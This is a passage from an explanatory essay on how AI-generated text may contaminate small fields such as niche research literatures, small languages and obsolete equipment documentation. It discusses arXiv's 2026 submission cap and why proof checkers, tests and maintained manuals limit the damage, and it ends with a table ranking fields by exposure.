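A research speciality may have only a few dozen papers, and researchers have a strong incentive to add more because publications help their careers. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a temporary response to AI in its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Times Higher Education reported that the monthly total rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the cap.

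The limit may reduce the load on moderators without protecting a small speciality. Suppose a subject has 60 sound papers and gains six more each year. One person submitting at the limit could add 24 papers a year and match the number of sound papers in about 3.3 years (60/(24 − 6)). Other researchers would probably notice, but a small subject may have few of them, and each would have to spend time on papers they did not want to read.

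A thin paper may still be accurate and written by a person. Submissions may also have risen because AI helps people finish worthwhile work. Elazar and Antoniak estimated generated shares for large branches of computer science, so contamination of any small speciality remains an inference. The time needed to check a result also varies widely, from an afternoon to rerun a short calculation to perhaps years to repeat a field study of a rare animal.

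### Fields with cheap checks or protected sources

Formally verified mathematics is probably the least exposed field, even though AI produces much of the new work. A proof checker such as Lean examines every step of a proof written in a precise formal language and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, so a false proof would not pass no matter how many were generated. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof. Ordinary written proofs lack this protection, and an obscure branch of mathematics could still fill up with papers that nobody has read closely.

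Software with good tests has a weaker version of the same advantage. Developers can use the tests to screen generated programs with little effort, and users tend to report failures. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and they cannot establish whether a code comment gives the right reason for a design.

Official documentation stays reliable more because it is protected than because people check it. When a manufacturer or government agency keeps a current manual at a stable address, developers can give it extra weight and search tools can look there first. Generated text is also still uncommon on .gov and .edu sites. This protection lasts only as long as the owner maintains the pages. If a company drops a product and deletes its manual, a well-documented machine can become as exposed as the controller.

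### Ranking the fields

The order in the table is a judgement, because nobody has measured every field on all five tests. It depends most on whether a field has a lot of generated text and few people who can correct it. Obsolete equipment would move down several places if a survey found hardly any generated pages about it, and rare diseases would move up if chatbots turned out not to use the specialist references.

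| Rank | Field | Contamination | Model errors | Main reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small languages with translation tools but few editors | Measured in a Yiddish corpus; reported in Greenlandic Wikipedia | Measured for Yiddish | Translation is cheap and few people can check it |
| 2 | Herbal and foraging guides | Estimated for new herbal books by a detector company; unknown for training data | Inferred | Strong sales incentive and possibly fatal errors |
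| 3 | Obsolete industrial equipment | Inferred | Inferred | Very few documents; may attract little generated text |
| 4 | Rare diseases | Inferred, apart from a planted hoax | Measured | Severe harm, but good specialist references |
| 5 | Small research literatures | Measured only for broad fields | Inferred | Career incentives and slow checks |
| 6 | Languages without translation tools | Inferred | Inferred | Very sparse, but little generated text so far |
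| 7 | Little-used programming languages | Inferred, apart from isolated cases | Measured | Little code to learn from, but tests catch many errors |
| 8 | Case law | Documented in individual rulings | Measured | Large public record and citations that are easy to look up |
| 9 | Maintained official documentation | Measured as low on government and university sites | Inferred to be low | The owner can correct a single trusted copy |
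| 10 | Formally verified mathematics | Inferred to do little harm | Checked proof by proof | The checker rejects invalid proofs |
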